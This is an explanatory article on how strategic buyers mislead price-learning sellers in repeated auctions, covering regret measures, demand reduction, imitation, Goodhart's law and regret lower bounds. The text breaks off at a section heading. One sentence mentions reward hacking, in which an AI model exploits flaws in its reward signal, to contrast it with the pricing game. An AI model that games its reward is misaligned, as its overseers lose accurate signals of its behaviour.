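# Strategic buyers and price-learning sellers: how a learned pricing rule is gamed, and the defences

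## The repeated pricing game, the seller's proxy and Goodhart's law

Online sellers and auction platforms often set prices with algorithms that learn from buyers' past decisions. In the simplest case, the seller raises the price after a buyer accepts it and lowers it after the buyer refuses, until it is close to the most the buyer would pay. This method depends on buyers judging each offer by itself. A buyer who returns every day and knows that refusing today will lower tomorrow's price has a reason to refuse good offers. Huh and Kandasamy (2025), in *Strategy-robust Online Learning in Contextual Pricing*, give the example of a bakery that bids too low for its daily milk until the dairy cuts the price. Researchers call the dairy's mistake strategic overfitting.

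The problem draws on both machine learning, which supplies the pricing algorithms, and mechanism design, the branch of economics that studies which rules lead self-interested people to reveal what they know. Amin, Rostamizadeh and Syed (2013) combined the two in *Learning Prices for Repeated Auctions with Strategic Buyers*, using a model that many later papers have kept.

### The game

One seller meets one buyer in T rounds. In round t the seller has a new unit of the good and posts a price p_t between 0 and 1 as a take-it-or-leave-it offer. The buyer has a valuation v, the most it would pay for one unit. Only the buyer knows v. The buyer either accepts (a_t = 1) or rejects (a_t = 0). If the buyer accepts, the seller earns revenue of p_t and the buyer gets a surplus of v − p_t. After a rejection both get nothing, and the unit perishes.

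Versions of the game differ in whether the buyer's valuation v changes between rounds and in what the seller observes. *Revenue Optimization in Posted-Price Auctions with Strategic Buyers* (Mohri and Muñoz Medina, 2014) keeps v the same in every round, which is the easiest case to reason about. Amin and colleagues also let the buyer draw a new valuation v_t each round from a fixed distribution that only the buyer knows. In some versions, the buyer submits a bid b_t, wins if the bid is at least p_t, and pays p_t, so the seller sees a number instead of only a yes or a no.

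The seller counts revenue from all rounds equally. The buyer may care less about later rounds, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 expresses how much less. Over the whole game the buyer's surplus is

Σ_t γ^(t−1) · a_t · (v − p_t).

The sum of the weights, T_γ = 1 + γ + γ² + … + γ^(T−1), is the buyer's horizon. When T is large, it is about 1/(1−γ), or roughly 10 rounds for γ = 0.9 and 100 for γ = 0.99. A buyer with γ = 1 has a horizon of T, the same as the seller's. Amin and colleagues use examples from advertising to defend the assumption that buyers are less patient than sellers. An advertiser wants to reach people who looked at its product recently, and an advertisement for a film is almost worthless long after the release.

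A myopic buyer, also called truthful, accepts exactly when the price is at most its valuation. A strategic buyer knows the pricing algorithm and chooses the answers that maximize its total surplus. It knows the algorithm because the seller announces it before the first round and cannot depart from it later, an assumption called commitment. Mohri and Muñoz Medina defend this assumption as standard in mechanism design and consistent with practice on advertising exchanges, though it may seem to favour the buyer too much, since few firms publish their pricing code. Commitment also helps the seller by letting it promise to make only limited use of what it learns. *Repeated Sales with Heterogeneous Buyer Sophistication* (Patel, Pountourakis and Taggart, 2025) drops this assumption, so the seller is free to choose each price anew based on earlier answers.

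Buyers have a reason to game a learned price only if they expect to buy again. Earlier theory of price learning assumed a new buyer in each round, so no buyer had this incentive.

### Why advertising exchanges fit the model

When a person opens a web page, an advertising exchange can auction the empty slot while the page loads. It sends bidders a description of the page and the visitor, together with a reserve price, or "floor", which is the lowest price the publisher will accept. For years most exchanges ran second-price auctions, in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid or the floor, whichever is larger. Alcobendas, Diaz and colleagues (2023), in *Optimizing Floors in First Price Auctions*, give an example with one bidder who values the slot at $1 and another who values it at $3. The $3 bidder wins and pays $1 if the floor is 50 cents, or $2.50 if the floor is $2.50.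 Without the $1 bidder, the winner would always pay the floor, so the auction would become a posted price.

Amin and colleagues report that single-bidder auctions make up "a nontrivial fraction" of exchange traffic, and *Buy-it-now or Take-a-chance* (Celis, Lewis and colleagues, 2012) explains why they occur. A sportswear firm will pay extra for a reader of the sports pages, more if the reader lives in New York, and more again if the reader has been browsing for running shoes, but each added detail drives other bidders away. In the paper's data from Microsoft's exchange, the gap between the top two bids was on average larger than the sale price. When the second bid is that low, it puts little pressure on the winner, so the seller has to rely on the reserve to raise the price. *Optimizing Reserve Prices in Display Advertising Auctions* found in a field experiment at a major publisher that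 reserves raised revenue by 35% over a reserve of zero. The gain at Yahoo was much smaller, 1.3% on display advertising and 2.5% on video, but the comparison there was with floors that staff already set by hand.

The same bidders also return for later auctions. Nedelec, Calauzènes and colleagues (2021), in *Learning in repeated auctions*, contrast eBay, where a person takes part in a handful of auctions, with advertising, where a few intermediaries bid for many clients and meet the same seller billions of times. An intermediary that bids this often can plan its bids across auctions.

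Practice has since departed from the textbook version in some ways. Between 2018 and 2020, most of the largest exchanges switched to first-price auctions, in which winners pay what they bid. A lone bidder who sees the floor can still bid just that amount, so the floor keeps much of its role. Alcobendas and colleagues also report that large bidders use their market power to stop exchanges from computing floors with the same day's bids, or from setting one bidder a higher floor than others of its type. Google's advertising server similarly restricted publishers from setting different floors for different bidders under its unified pricing rules, a single floor-price system launched in 2019. In a US court filing, Google (2025) proposed to drop the rules and allow such floors, and Rijo (2026), in *Explaining unified pricing rules*, dates the rules' retirement to December 2025. Floors for individual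 bidders bring the market closer to the game between one seller and one buyer.

### What the algorithm does, and two ways to score it

The seller faces a bandit problem, a repeated choice among options in which it sees only the payoff of the option it chose. If the buyer rejects a price of 0.6, the seller does not learn whether the buyer would have paid 0.5. Bandit algorithms first try various prices, then favour those that earned most. UCB, a standard method, adds a bonus to each price's average revenue and offers the price with the highest total. The bonus shrinks as that price is tried more often. EXP3, another standard method, draws prices at random and gradually makes the profitable ones more likely.

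A cruder version shows the arithmetic. Suppose T is 1,000 and the seller tries each of the prices 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0 twenty times, then posts whichever price earned the most for the remaining 900 rounds. A truthful buyer with a valuation of 0.8 accepts the first four prices. The seller earns the most at 0.8 and settles on it, so total revenue is 40 from the trials plus 720 afterwards, or 760.

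Learning theorists judge the result by its regret, the revenue lost relative to the best single price. Let b_t stand for the highest price the buyer would have accepted in round t, or for the bid in versions with bids. Then

hindsight regret = max_p Σ_t p · 1{b_t ≥ p} − Σ_t a_t p_t,

where 1{b_t ≥ p} equals 1 if the buyer would have taken price p in that round and 0 otherwise. In the example this is 800 − 760 = 40. A no-regret algorithm is one whose regret per round goes to zero as T grows. Against buyers who do not scheme, very little regret is achievable: Kleinberg and Leighton proved in 2003 that for a fixed valuation the unavoidable loss grows only as log log T, which hardly moves between a thousand rounds and a million.

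But hindsight regret takes the buyer's answers as given. Suppose the buyer whose valuation is 0.8 accepts no price above 0.2. The trials now earn 4 and the remaining rounds earn 180, so revenue falls from 760 to 184. The best fixed price against those answers would have earned 200, so hindsight regret is 16, which is lower than before even though the seller earns far less. Amin and colleagues concede that the no-regret guarantee holds in such a case but call the guarantee "fairly useless".

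Their replacement is strategic regret, which compares revenue with what the best fixed price would have earned from a truthful buyer. For a fixed valuation,

strategic regret = T·v − Σ_t a_t p_t,

and in the example that is 800 − 184 = 616. When valuations vary, the benchmark becomes T · p* · Pr(v ≥ p*), where p* is the price that maximises p · Pr(v ≥ p), and the seller's expected revenue takes the place of the sum. If valuations spread evenly between 0 and 1, for instance, p* is 0.5 and the benchmark is a quarter per round. The comparison with a truthful buyer is fair because a seller who knew the valuation could have had that revenue, or as near to it as makes no difference. It would post a price just under v in every round and never change it, and a buyer who cannot move the price gains nothing by refusing.

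Switching to policy regret, a less drastic repair, does not help. Policy regret is a stronger notion from the theory of bandits that accounts for how an adaptive opponent would have responded had the algorithm behaved differently. But a buyer can decide before the first round to reject every price above 0.2 and follow that plan whatever the seller does. Against such a buyer, policy regret equals hindsight regret, and both are small.

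Terms vary somewhat between authors. Huh and Kandasamy use "standard regret" for the loss when every buyer bids truthfully. With several buyers, they define "strategic regret" at the worst Nash equilibrium, the one that costs the seller most. In a Nash equilibrium, no buyer could do better by changing only its own strategy.

### Goodhart's law

Writing on British monetary policy in 1975, Charles Goodhart argued that any "observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" under pressure when it is used for control. The popular version is that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) define a Goodhart effect as occurring when optimisation causes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse. They distinguish four variants, all of which can affect a seller.

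In the regressional variant the proxy equals the goal plus noise, so selecting for a high proxy also selects for favourable noise. The price that did best in twenty trials probably owed a little of its result to luck. *Embedded Agency* (2019) treats this variant as the easiest to handle, since a statistician can correct for it, though Manheim and Garrabrant argue that an inexact measure always diverges from the goal to some degree. In the extremal variant optimisation reaches a region where the old relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds, as when a seller who has seen demand only at low prices extrapolates to high ones. In the causal variant the optimiser's own intervention breaks the link. A shop may see high prices and high sales together in December because holiday demand drives both, but raising prices in February will not recreate that demand. In the adversarial variant another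 agent, with goals of its own, breaks the link.

The deceived seller is a case of the adversarial variant of Goodhart's law. For any price p, the seller wants to know p times the probability that the buyer's valuation is at least p, but it can compute only p times the share of offers at p that the buyer accepted. If the buyer is truthful, the second quantity estimates the first. A strategic buyer makes the two differ, so the algorithm finds the price that maximizes the second quantity rather than the first. The seller knows how much money it has received but misjudges what other prices would have brought in.

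Manheim and Garrabrant divide the adversarial variant further. In cobra effects, the person in charge deliberately rewards the measure and others produce it by the wrong means. The name comes from a supposed bounty on dead cobras in colonial India that led people to breed them. In adversarial misalignment, the other agent already has its own aim and acts on what it knows about how the measure will guide decisions. Pricing fits adversarial misalignment better because the seller never meant to reward refusals, although a rule that lowers the price after a refusal does reward them.

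El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call the law weak when over-optimising the measure is merely useless for the goal, and strong when it does harm. In their analysis, the difference depends on the tail of the distribution of the discrepancy between measure and goal. Here the buyer chooses the discrepancy, so their theorem does not carry over directly. But the example fits their description of the strong form, because a seller who ignored all data and posted 0.6 in every round would have collected 600 from the same buyer, while the learning algorithm collected 184.

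*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) surveys a related failure, reward hacking, in which an AI model under training exploits flaws in its own reward signal. In the pricing game, the buyer corrupts the data from which the seller computes its measure, and the pricing algorithm itself exploits no flaw.

### Separating the cost of gaming from the cost of learning

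Huang, Liu and Wang (2018), in *Learning Optimal Reserve Price against Non-myopic Bidders*, turn this into bookkeeping. Write OPT(values) for the revenue of the best fixed price on the true valuations and OPT(bids) for its counterpart on the bids the seller actually saw. Then

OPT(values) − revenue = (OPT(values) − OPT(bids)) + (OPT(bids) − revenue).

They call the first bracket game-theoretic regret. It is the Goodhart gap, the difference between the target and the best achievable score on the measure. They call the second bracket learning regret, which is the hindsight regret defined above. With a fixed valuation, the two add up to strategic regret. The figures for the two buyers in the example, both with a valuation of 0.8, are as follows.

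| | Truthful buyer | Buyer who accepts nothing above 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| OPT(values) | 800 | 800 |
| OPT(bids) | 800 | 200 |
| Revenue | 760 | 184 |
| Lost to gaming | 0 | 600 |
| Lost to slow learning | 40 | 16 |

A better bandit algorithm can recover at most the 16. To recover any of the 600, the seller has to change how the buyer behaves, though it doesn't need perfect honesty. If every bid is within a small distance α of the true valuation, the seller can take the best fixed price for the valuations and lower it by α. Whenever the valuation is at least the old price, the bid is at least the new one, so no sale is lost and each sale brings in α less. The Goodhart gap is therefore at most αT. Huang and colleagues rely on this tolerance in their algorithm, which uses techniques from data privacy to keep bids close to valuations.

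But the two losses are linked. A seller can reduce its learning regret by responding faster to each answer, but this also gives each refusal more influence over later prices. Amin and colleagues note that the smaller the algorithm's hindsight regret, the sooner its prices fall to the price at which a deceptive buyer has decided to start buying.

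## How a buyer misleads a price-learning algorithm

The buyer in the earlier example, who accepted nothing above 0.2, responded as a buyer with a lower valuation would. Patel and colleagues call this strategic demand reduction and note that it can exploit any pricing algorithm that learns. Amin and colleagues describe a general form, in which the buyer picks a small ε and accepts only prices below it. A buyer whose valuation is far above ε gives up some early purchases, then buys at low prices for the rest of the game.

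### Refusing the high price

Suppose the seller can post only two prices, 0.2 and 0.8, and the buyer's valuation is 0.9 in all 1,000 rounds. The seller tries 0.8 for 50 rounds and 0.2 for the next 50. For the remaining 900 rounds, it posts the price that earned more in the trials. A truthful buyer accepts every offer. The trials earn 40 at 0.8 and 10 at 0.2, so the seller chooses 0.8 and its total revenue is 770. The buyer's surplus is only 130, because it gains 0.1 on each of its 950 purchases at 0.8.

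A buyer who always refuses 0.8 makes the first trial useless to the seller. The seller keeps the price at 0.2, so revenue falls to 190 and the buyer's surplus rises to 665. The refusals cost the buyer 5, because it passes up 50 purchases that would each have given it a surplus of 0.1. But it then pays 0.6 less in each of the last 900 rounds, which saves it 540.

The buyer can accept some of the offers at 0.8 and still mislead the seller. The trial of 0.2 earns 10, so the lie works as long as the trial of 0.8 earns less. Twelve acceptances at 0.8 bring in 9.6, and a thirteenth would bring the total to 10.4. The buyer therefore gives up the least by accepting 12 of the 50 offers at 0.8.

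| | Truthful buyer | Refuses every offer of 0.8 | Accepts 12 of 50 offers of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue from the trial of 0.8 | 40 | 0 | 9.6 |
| Revenue from the trial of 0.2 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Price the seller keeps | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Total revenue | 770 | 190 | 199.6 |
| Buyer's surplus | 130 | 665 | 666.2 |
| Hindsight regret | 30 | 10 | 0.4 |
| Strategic regret | 30 | 610 | 600.4 |

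Both kinds of regret here compare revenue with what the better of the two available prices would have earned, so the benchmark for strategic regret is 800, not T·v = 900. Hindsight regret also depends on how the buyer would have answered offers the seller never made. The table's figures rest on the assumption that the buyer would have kept refusing 0.8 at the same rate. The seller's hindsight regret is lower against either liar than against the honest buyer, and it is almost zero against the cheapest lie.

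The lie that costs the buyer least is also hard to recognise. The buyer accepts 12 of 50 offers at 0.8 and all 50 at 0.2, which is the record a seller would expect from an honest buyer whose valuation varies from day to day and reaches 0.8 about a quarter of the time.

An algorithm with lower hindsight regret gives in sooner. Suppose the buyer accepts every price up to ε and rejects every higher one. The best fixed price against those answers is ε, which earns ε in every round. Each round in which the seller asks for more earns nothing and adds ε to the seller's hindsight regret, and no other round can reduce that regret. A seller with hindsight regret R can therefore have asked for more than ε in at most R/ε rounds. In the example, this limit is 10/0.2 = 50 rounds, the same as in the first trial.

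The same bound limits how low a price the buyer can safely hold out for. With R at 30 and T at 1,000, a buyer who accepts nothing above 0.02 has no guarantee that the price will ever fall that low, because R/ε is 1,500, which exceeds T. A seller who learns slowly may keep the price above 0.02 for the whole game, so this buyer would never buy.

Impatience also limits the buyer, because the refusals come first and the cheap purchases later. If the buyer discounts by γ per round, refusing all 50 offers is profitable when 0.1·(1 − γ^50) < 0.6·γ^100, leaving out a negligible term for the end of the game. This requires γ^50 > 1/3, or γ above about 0.978, a horizon of 46 rounds. If the seller shortens both trials to ten rounds, its regret against a truthful buyer falls from 30 to 6, an improvement by the usual standard. But the condition becomes γ^10 > 1/3, so any buyer with γ above about 0.896,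 a horizon of fewer than ten rounds, now profits from lying. Amin and colleagues prove that every algorithm suffers strategic regret proportional to T when the buyer does not discount at all.

### Sealed bids and the empirical price

A seller who asks for bids learns more from each round, but buyers can then tell some lies without losing anything in that round. Huang and colleagues consider a seller who charges 0.5 on the first day and on every later day posts the empirical price, which is the fixed price that would have earned the most from all past bids. A buyer who considers only the current day does best to bid truthfully, because the bid determines whether they buy that day but not the price they pay.

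For the same reason, a false bid reduces the bidder's surplus today only if the price falls between the bid and the valuation. At a price of 0.5, a bidder with a valuation of 0.9 gets the same result from a bid of 0.5 as from a bid of 0.9, and a bidder with a valuation of 0.4 loses whether it bids 0.4 or 0.3. In the game with posted prices, by contrast, a buyer who refuses a price below its valuation always gives up that day's surplus.

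Suppose a single bidder with a valuation of 0.9 comes every day. If it bids honestly on the first day, the only bid on record is 0.9, so the price rises to 0.9 on the second day and the bidder's surplus is zero from then on. If it bids 0.5 every day instead, it still wins the first day's unit and the price stays at 0.5, so the lie costs it nothing and is worth 0.4 a day. The bidder can gain more by bidding 0.1 on the first day. It loses that day's unit, and with it a surplus of 0.4, but the price falls to 0.1 on the second day. It then makes 0.8 a day instead of 0.4, and so recovers the lost surplus by the end of the second day.

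With several bidders, those who cannot afford the current price cause much of its fall. Suppose the price is 0.5, the first bidder wins by bidding 0.5, and the next bidder values the item at 0.4. An honest bid of 0.4 would lower the price to 0.4, because two sales at 0.4 earn more than one at 0.5. A bid of 0.3 lowers it to 0.3, because two sales at that price still earn 0.6. The bidder loses nothing by bidding low, since it was going to lose anyway. Bidders who do want to buy bid exactly the current price, which gives the seller no reason to raise it. Huang and colleagues conclude that the price may converge to near zero.

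They blame two features of the rule. Many lies cost the buyer nothing, and a single bid can greatly affect later prices. The first bid has the most influence because it alone sets the second day's price.

### Imitating another buyer

A buyer can mislead the seller without leaving inconsistencies in the data by deciding at the start which other buyer to resemble and then always acting as that buyer would. Refusing an offer of 0.3 after accepting one of 0.5, for instance, would be inconsistent with any fixed valuation. *The Limits of Optimal Pricing in the Dark* (Dawkins, Han and Xu, 2021) calls this strategy imitation. The seller in the paper's model knows nothing about the buyer beforehand, so it cannot tell an imitator from a buyer who really has those preferences. The buyer could even announce the false preferences on the first day, and the seller would not need to learn them.

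The seller offers divisible goods at a price per unit and pays a production cost c(x) for a quantity x. The buyer values that quantity at v(x) but imitates a buyer with another value function, u(x). If production is free and there is one good, the buyer does best to imitate one who values the good at practically nothing. With a production cost this fails, because the seller would rather not sell. Imitating the cost function also fails, because the seller could then make no profit at any quantity and would set a price at which the buyer buys nothing.

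The best imitation leaves the seller just enough profit to make the sale the buyer wants. The buyer chooses a target quantity x\* and acts as if it were worth p\* in total, with a fraction of the target worth the same fraction of p\* and anything beyond the target worth nothing extra. The seller must prefer supplying all of x\* to supplying a fraction α of it, so p\* has to satisfy

p\* − c(x\*) ≥ α·p\* − c(α·x\*) for every α between 0 and 1.

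The buyer takes the smallest p\* that does so, and picks the x\* that maximises v(x\*) − p\*.

The profit left to the seller depends on how its costs change with output. In one example, the buyer values x units at v(x) = 64√x and the seller's cost is c(x) = x², so each further unit costs more to make than the last. An imitating buyer aims for 4 units and pays 8 per unit, which leaves the seller a profit of 16 and the buyer a surplus of 96. An honest buyer would also buy 4 units, but at 16 per unit, for a profit of 48 and a surplus of 64. The seller still profits from the imitating buyer because the price has to cover the cost of the last unit, and the earlier units cost less. When the cost function is concave, so each further unit costs less to make, the price only has to cover the total cost, and the seller makes no profit.

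When costs are concave, imitation is also the best manipulation of any kind. Dawkins and colleagues show that the buyer then gets the largest value of v(x) − c(x), which is everything the trade can produce, so no other plan could get more unless the seller sold at a loss. When costs are convex, as in the first example and in most economic models, their result establishes only that the buyer's strategy is the best imitation, and some inconsistent pattern of purchases might do better.

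Dawkins and colleagues show that with many goods, it is NP-hard for the buyer to find the best function to imitate, or even to get reasonably close, so no efficient method exists unless P equals NP. This gives some protection to a seller of many goods, but not to a seller of a single good, for which the calculation is easy. The seller cannot rely on more flexible pricing either. Allowing any concave price schedule leaves the outcome unchanged, and in another of their examples an additional schedule makes the seller worse off, because the buyer finds a new function to imitate that exploits the extra option. Dawkins and colleagues compare this to overfitting, in which a more flexible model fits its training data better but predicts worse.

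A more general result about Stackelberg games explains why a learning seller is so exposed. In these games a leader commits to a strategy and a follower then responds, as a buyer responds to a posted price. *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games* (Birmpas, Gan and colleagues, 2020) shows what happens when the leader has to learn the follower's preferences by watching its responses. The follower can bring about any outcome that gives the leader at least her maximin utility, the amount she can guarantee herself whatever the follower does. It does this by giving the desired response to one strategy and the most damaging response to all the others. A seller of perishable goods has a maximin utility of zero, because the buyer may refuse every price, so the buyer can bring about any positive price, however low. The responses need not look suspicious, because the result still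 holds when the follower is restricted to the regular patterns that real preferences would produce.

### Imitation when other bidders compete

Competition protects the seller somewhat. *How to Manipulate Truthful Prior-dependent Mechanisms?* (Tang and Zeng, 2016) analyses the Myerson auction, which earns the most revenue possible when the seller knows how each bidder's valuation is distributed. In its example, two bidders have valuations spread evenly between 0 and 1. If both bid honestly, each has an expected surplus of 1/12 per auction. If the second bidder instead always bids some tiny ε, the seller concludes that this bidder's valuation is always ε. The seller then sells to the first bidder only when that bidder's valuation is above roughly 0.5, and otherwise sells to the second bidder for ε. The second bidder wins about half the time and pays almost nothing, so its expected surplus rises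 to nearly 1/4.

When both bidders manipulate, they settle on imitating bidders whose valuations are spread evenly between 1/4 and 1/2. The seller then earns 1/3 per sale, as in an ordinary first-price auction, compared with 5/12 if both had been honest. A second-price auction with no reserve would also have earned 1/3, so here the manipulation cancels the whole benefit of learning about the bidders.

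A buyer can also deceive the seller by bidding too much. *Thresholding at the monopoly price* (Nedelec, Calauzènes and colleagues, 2018) presents a strategy for a bidder who knows nothing about its competitors. The paper assumes a second-price auction in which the seller sets each bidder's reserve at the best fixed price for that bidder's past bids. An honest bidder whose valuations are spread evenly between 0 and 1 would face a reserve of 0.5. The strategic bidder bids honestly when its valuation v is above 0.5 and bids 0.25/(1 − v) when it is lower, so a valuation of 0.2 becomes a bid of about 0.31. Any reserve between 0.25 and 0.5 would then earn the seller the same from this bidder alone, and a slight adjustment to the bids makes 0.25 the seller's best choice. The bidder sometimes wins at a price above its valuation, but it also wins slots that it could not have bought with a reserve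 of 0.5. Against one honest competitor, its surplus rises by 57%.

The bidder's expected payment does not change, however. The extra surplus comes from slots that the high reserve would have left unsold, so the seller loses nothing in this instance. A bidder's gain from manipulation is therefore a poor guide to the seller's loss. Sellers who also use personal data to set prices face another kind of imitation, in which buyers falsify that data.

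### Why policy regret does not detect the problem

Learning theorists already knew that hindsight regret can mislead when an opponent reacts. *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (Arora, Dekel and Tewari, 2012) points out that this measure compares the algorithm with an impossible alternative. For a seller, the alternative is to collect revenue from one set of prices while the buyer reacts to the different prices actually posted. An algorithm can score well on this test by "merely learning how to make its competitors look bad", which means provoking reactions under which every option does badly.

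They proposed policy regret as a remedy. It replays the game from the first round with a constant price and lets the opponent react to that price. Writing r_t(p_1, …, p_t) for the revenue in round t after the prices p_1 to p_t,

policy regret = max_p Σ_t r_t(p, …, p) − Σ_t r_t(p_1, …, p_t).

Policy regret does detect some traps that hindsight regret misses. An opponent might look only at the first move and, if it was the wrong one, make every later round worthless. All options are then equally bad, so hindsight regret is zero, but policy regret grows in proportion to T because a different first move would have avoided the whole loss. Arora, Dekel and Tewari prove that no algorithm can keep policy regret low against every opponent of this sort, though an algorithm can if the opponent's memory is bounded.

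The buyer who always refuses 0.8 sets no such trap, because its answers do not depend on earlier prices. If the seller replayed the game, it would earn nothing by charging 0.8 throughout and 200 by charging 0.2 throughout. Policy regret is therefore 10, the same as hindsight regret, while strategic regret is 610.

The replay is misleading because it changes the seller's prices but keeps the buyer's plan, which the buyer adopted only because the seller's algorithm rewards it. If the seller had committed to 0.8 for the whole game, the same buyer would have accepted every time and earned a surplus of 100 instead of nothing. Strategic regret accounts for this change in the buyer's behaviour.

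The seller also cannot work out its policy regret from its own records. Suppose the buyer refuses 0.8 during the trial but would have accepted it at any time after round 100. The seller never offers 0.8 again, so its records look the same as before. Yet a constant price of 0.8 would have earned 720 from this buyer, which makes the policy regret 530 instead of 10. The buyer gets 665 under either plan, so it has no reason to prefer one.

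Later work gives no reason to expect more from policy regret when opponents pursue their own interests. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (Arora, Dinitz and colleagues, 2018) shows that hindsight regret and policy regret can conflict, so that any play with low hindsight regret has high policy regret, and vice versa. But low hindsight regret implies low policy regret when both players use stable no-regret algorithms, such as EXP3, whose choices barely change when a few observations do. In these games, a seller who already has low hindsight regret learns nothing new by checking policy regret.

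### What changes when each buyer comes only once

*AI in Action* (Waizmann, 2025) also models strategic buyers, but they have no interest in later prices. The firm uses Q-learning, a standard form of reinforcement learning. The algorithm keeps an estimate of the profit from each action, usually takes the action with the highest estimate, and occasionally tries another. In each period it faces a new consumer who understands the algorithm and chooses whatever is best for them in that period.

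If consumers see the firm's action before they decide, as they do with a posted price, the algorithm learns the best action the firm could have committed to and in the long run earns the profit from that action. Each consumer buys whenever the price is acceptable, whether or not they know the history. With posted prices, then, buyers' sophistication harms the seller only if they also care about future prices.

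The result is different if consumers get only a noisy signal of what the firm has done. In one of Waizmann's examples, a retailer chooses between good and poor repair service, while customers with a defective product choose between a repair and a refund. In one state of the economy, the retailer makes 2 when it provides good service and the customer asks for a repair, and 1 when it provides poor service and the customer returns the product. If customers can see the algorithm's past data, they can predict its usual choice, and they come to trust that prediction over the signal. Once they expect poor service, they return the product even when the service is good. The algorithm then earns nothing when it tries good service, and it can remain stuck at a profit of 1.

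Waizmann finds that hiding the algorithm's inputs solves this problem if the signals are precise and the firm has enough private information about its own situation. Customers then have to rely on what they observe, so they reward good service, and the algorithm learns to provide it. In this example, the customers' payoff also rises, from 1 to 3.

A seller with one returning buyer cannot hide the pricing algorithm's inputs in this way, because those inputs are the buyer's own responses to the prices they have seen.

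## Why no algorithm profits from learning about a fully patient buyer

Each lie described so far exploits a particular kind of algorithm, so a seller might hope that a cleverer one would be immune. Amin and colleagues prove that none is. For every pricing algorithm and every discount factor, there is a valuation v for which

strategic regret ≥ T_γ / 12,

where T_γ is the buyer's horizon. A buyer who does not discount has a horizon of T, so the seller loses at least a twelfth of a unit of revenue per round, however long the game lasts. Over 1,000 rounds that comes to at least 83. For a buyer with γ = 0.99 the guaranteed loss is only about 8, and for γ = 0.9 it is less than 1, so the bound is a serious obstacle only when the buyer is patient.

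### From a repeated game to a single sale

The proof turns any pricing algorithm into a mechanism for selling one unit once, then shows that every such mechanism loses a lot on some buyer.

Any pricing algorithm can be turned into a mechanism for selling a single unit. For each possible valuation b, a buyer with that valuation has a plan that maximises their total surplus against the algorithm, and playing that plan produces a list of prices and answers. In the single-unit sale, the buyer reports a valuation b, and the seller draws a round from the list for b, choosing round t with probability γ^(t−1)/T_γ. If the list shows an acceptance in that round, the buyer gets the unit at that round's price. Otherwise there is no sale.

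Write a_t(b) and p_t(b) for the answers and prices on the list. A buyer with valuation v who reports b then has an expected surplus of

(1/T_γ) · Σ_t γ^(t−1) · a_t(b) · (v − p_t(b)).

Apart from the factor 1/T_γ, this is what the buyer would earn in the repeated game by following the plan of a buyer with valuation b. The plan for its true valuation v is at least as good for it by definition, so it does best to report v, and the one-shot mechanism is incentive compatible. A false report gains nothing because the lists already contain every profitable deception. The buyer also cannot expect to lose by taking part, because it could have refused every price in the repeated game.

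The next step needs only two valuations, 1/4 and 1/2. Let q be the probability that a buyer who reports 1/4 gets the unit, and r its expected payment. A buyer whose valuation is 1/4 never expects to lose, so r ≤ q/4. If a buyer with valuation 1/2 reported 1/4, its surplus would be q/2 − r, which is at least r. Reporting truthfully has to give this buyer at least as much surplus, so the seller can collect no more than 1/2 − r from it. Compared with collecting the full valuation, the seller loses 1/4 − r on the low buyer and at least r on the high one. These losses add up to at least 1/4, so one of them is at least 1/8. Amin and colleagues do the last step more loosely and get 1/12.

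In the repeated game, the seller counts every round equally, whereas the one-shot mechanism gives later rounds less weight. If the buyer never pays more than v, the seller's loss in each round, v − a_t·p_t, is never negative. Giving later rounds full weight therefore cannot reduce the total loss, so strategic regret is at least T_γ times the one-shot loss. But a seller can sometimes induce a buyer to overpay, for instance by charging 1 in the first round and promising free units in all later rounds to a buyer who accepts. Amin and colleagues cover this case in a separate lemma. Since the buyer can stop buying at any time, the surplus it expects from the remaining rounds is never negative. Any overpayment must therefore come before the gains that make up for it. Discounting shrinks those later gains more than the earlier losses, so the buyer's surplus is at least as large without discounting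 as with it, and the lower bound on regret still holds.

Averaging over valuations gives a better constant. Suppose the valuation is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, with mean 1/2. The economist Roger Myerson showed in 1981 that, with one buyer, no one-shot mechanism earns more in expectation than the best posted price. Here that price is 0.5, which earns 1/4 on average. The average loss is therefore at least 1/2 − 1/4 = 1/4, and the loss for some valuation must be at least as large as the average. Strategic regret is then at least T_γ/4 for some buyer, or 250 over 1,000 rounds without discounting.

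### Lost sales against information rents

*The Power of Menus in Dynamic Pricing* (Zuo, 2026) reaches the same T_γ/4 with only two valuations, and the derivation shows what causes the loss. The valuations are v_L < v_H, and X is the number of units a buyer with valuation v_L gets over the game, with each unit weighted by the buyer's discount factor for that round.

Every unit withheld from the low buyer is a lost sale, so the seller loses at least v_L·(T_γ − X) on that buyer. But the high buyer could copy the low buyer's answers and get the same units at the same prices, for a surplus of at least (v_H − v_L)·X. To stop it from doing so, the seller has to leave it at least that much surplus, which economists call an information rent. Selling more to the low buyer reduces the lost sales but raises the rent. The two losses are equal when X = T_γ·v_L/v_H, and each is then

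T_γ · v_L·(v_H − v_L)/v_H.

With valuations of 1/2 and 1, this is T_γ/4. The seller can shift the loss from one buyer to the other, but it cannot bring both losses below T_γ/4.

Suppose there are 1,000 rounds without discounting, and the seller knows that the buyer values the good at either 0.5 or 1. Some possible pricing rules and their costs follow.

| Pricing rule | Revenue lost if v = 0.5 | Revenue lost if v = 1 |
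|---|---|---|
| 0.5 in every round | 0 | 500 |
| 1 in every round | 500 | 0 |
| A coin toss between 0.5 and 1 in every round | 250 on average | 250 on average |
| 0.75 throughout if the buyer accepts the first offer; otherwise 1 until round 500, then 0.5 | 250 | 250 |

Under the last rule, the seller learns the valuation in the first round but does no better than the seller who tosses a coin and ignores every answer. A buyer with a valuation of 1 gets a surplus of 250 whether it accepts 0.75 throughout or refuses and waits for the lower price. A first price slightly below 0.75 is therefore enough to make it accept, while a buyer with a valuation of 0.5 refuses.

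Amin and colleagues make a similar point with a seller who draws each price at random. The buyer answers truthfully because its answers don't affect later prices, and the seller soon has a good estimate of what the buyer would pay. The estimate would not be reliable if the seller planned to use it to set later prices, because the buyer would then have a reason to answer falsely.

Zuo's bound also covers sellers who offer menus, which let the buyer choose among several combinations of quantity and payment. However, menus do allow a seller to reduce its loss to the order of T_γ.

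### A seller who knows the odds

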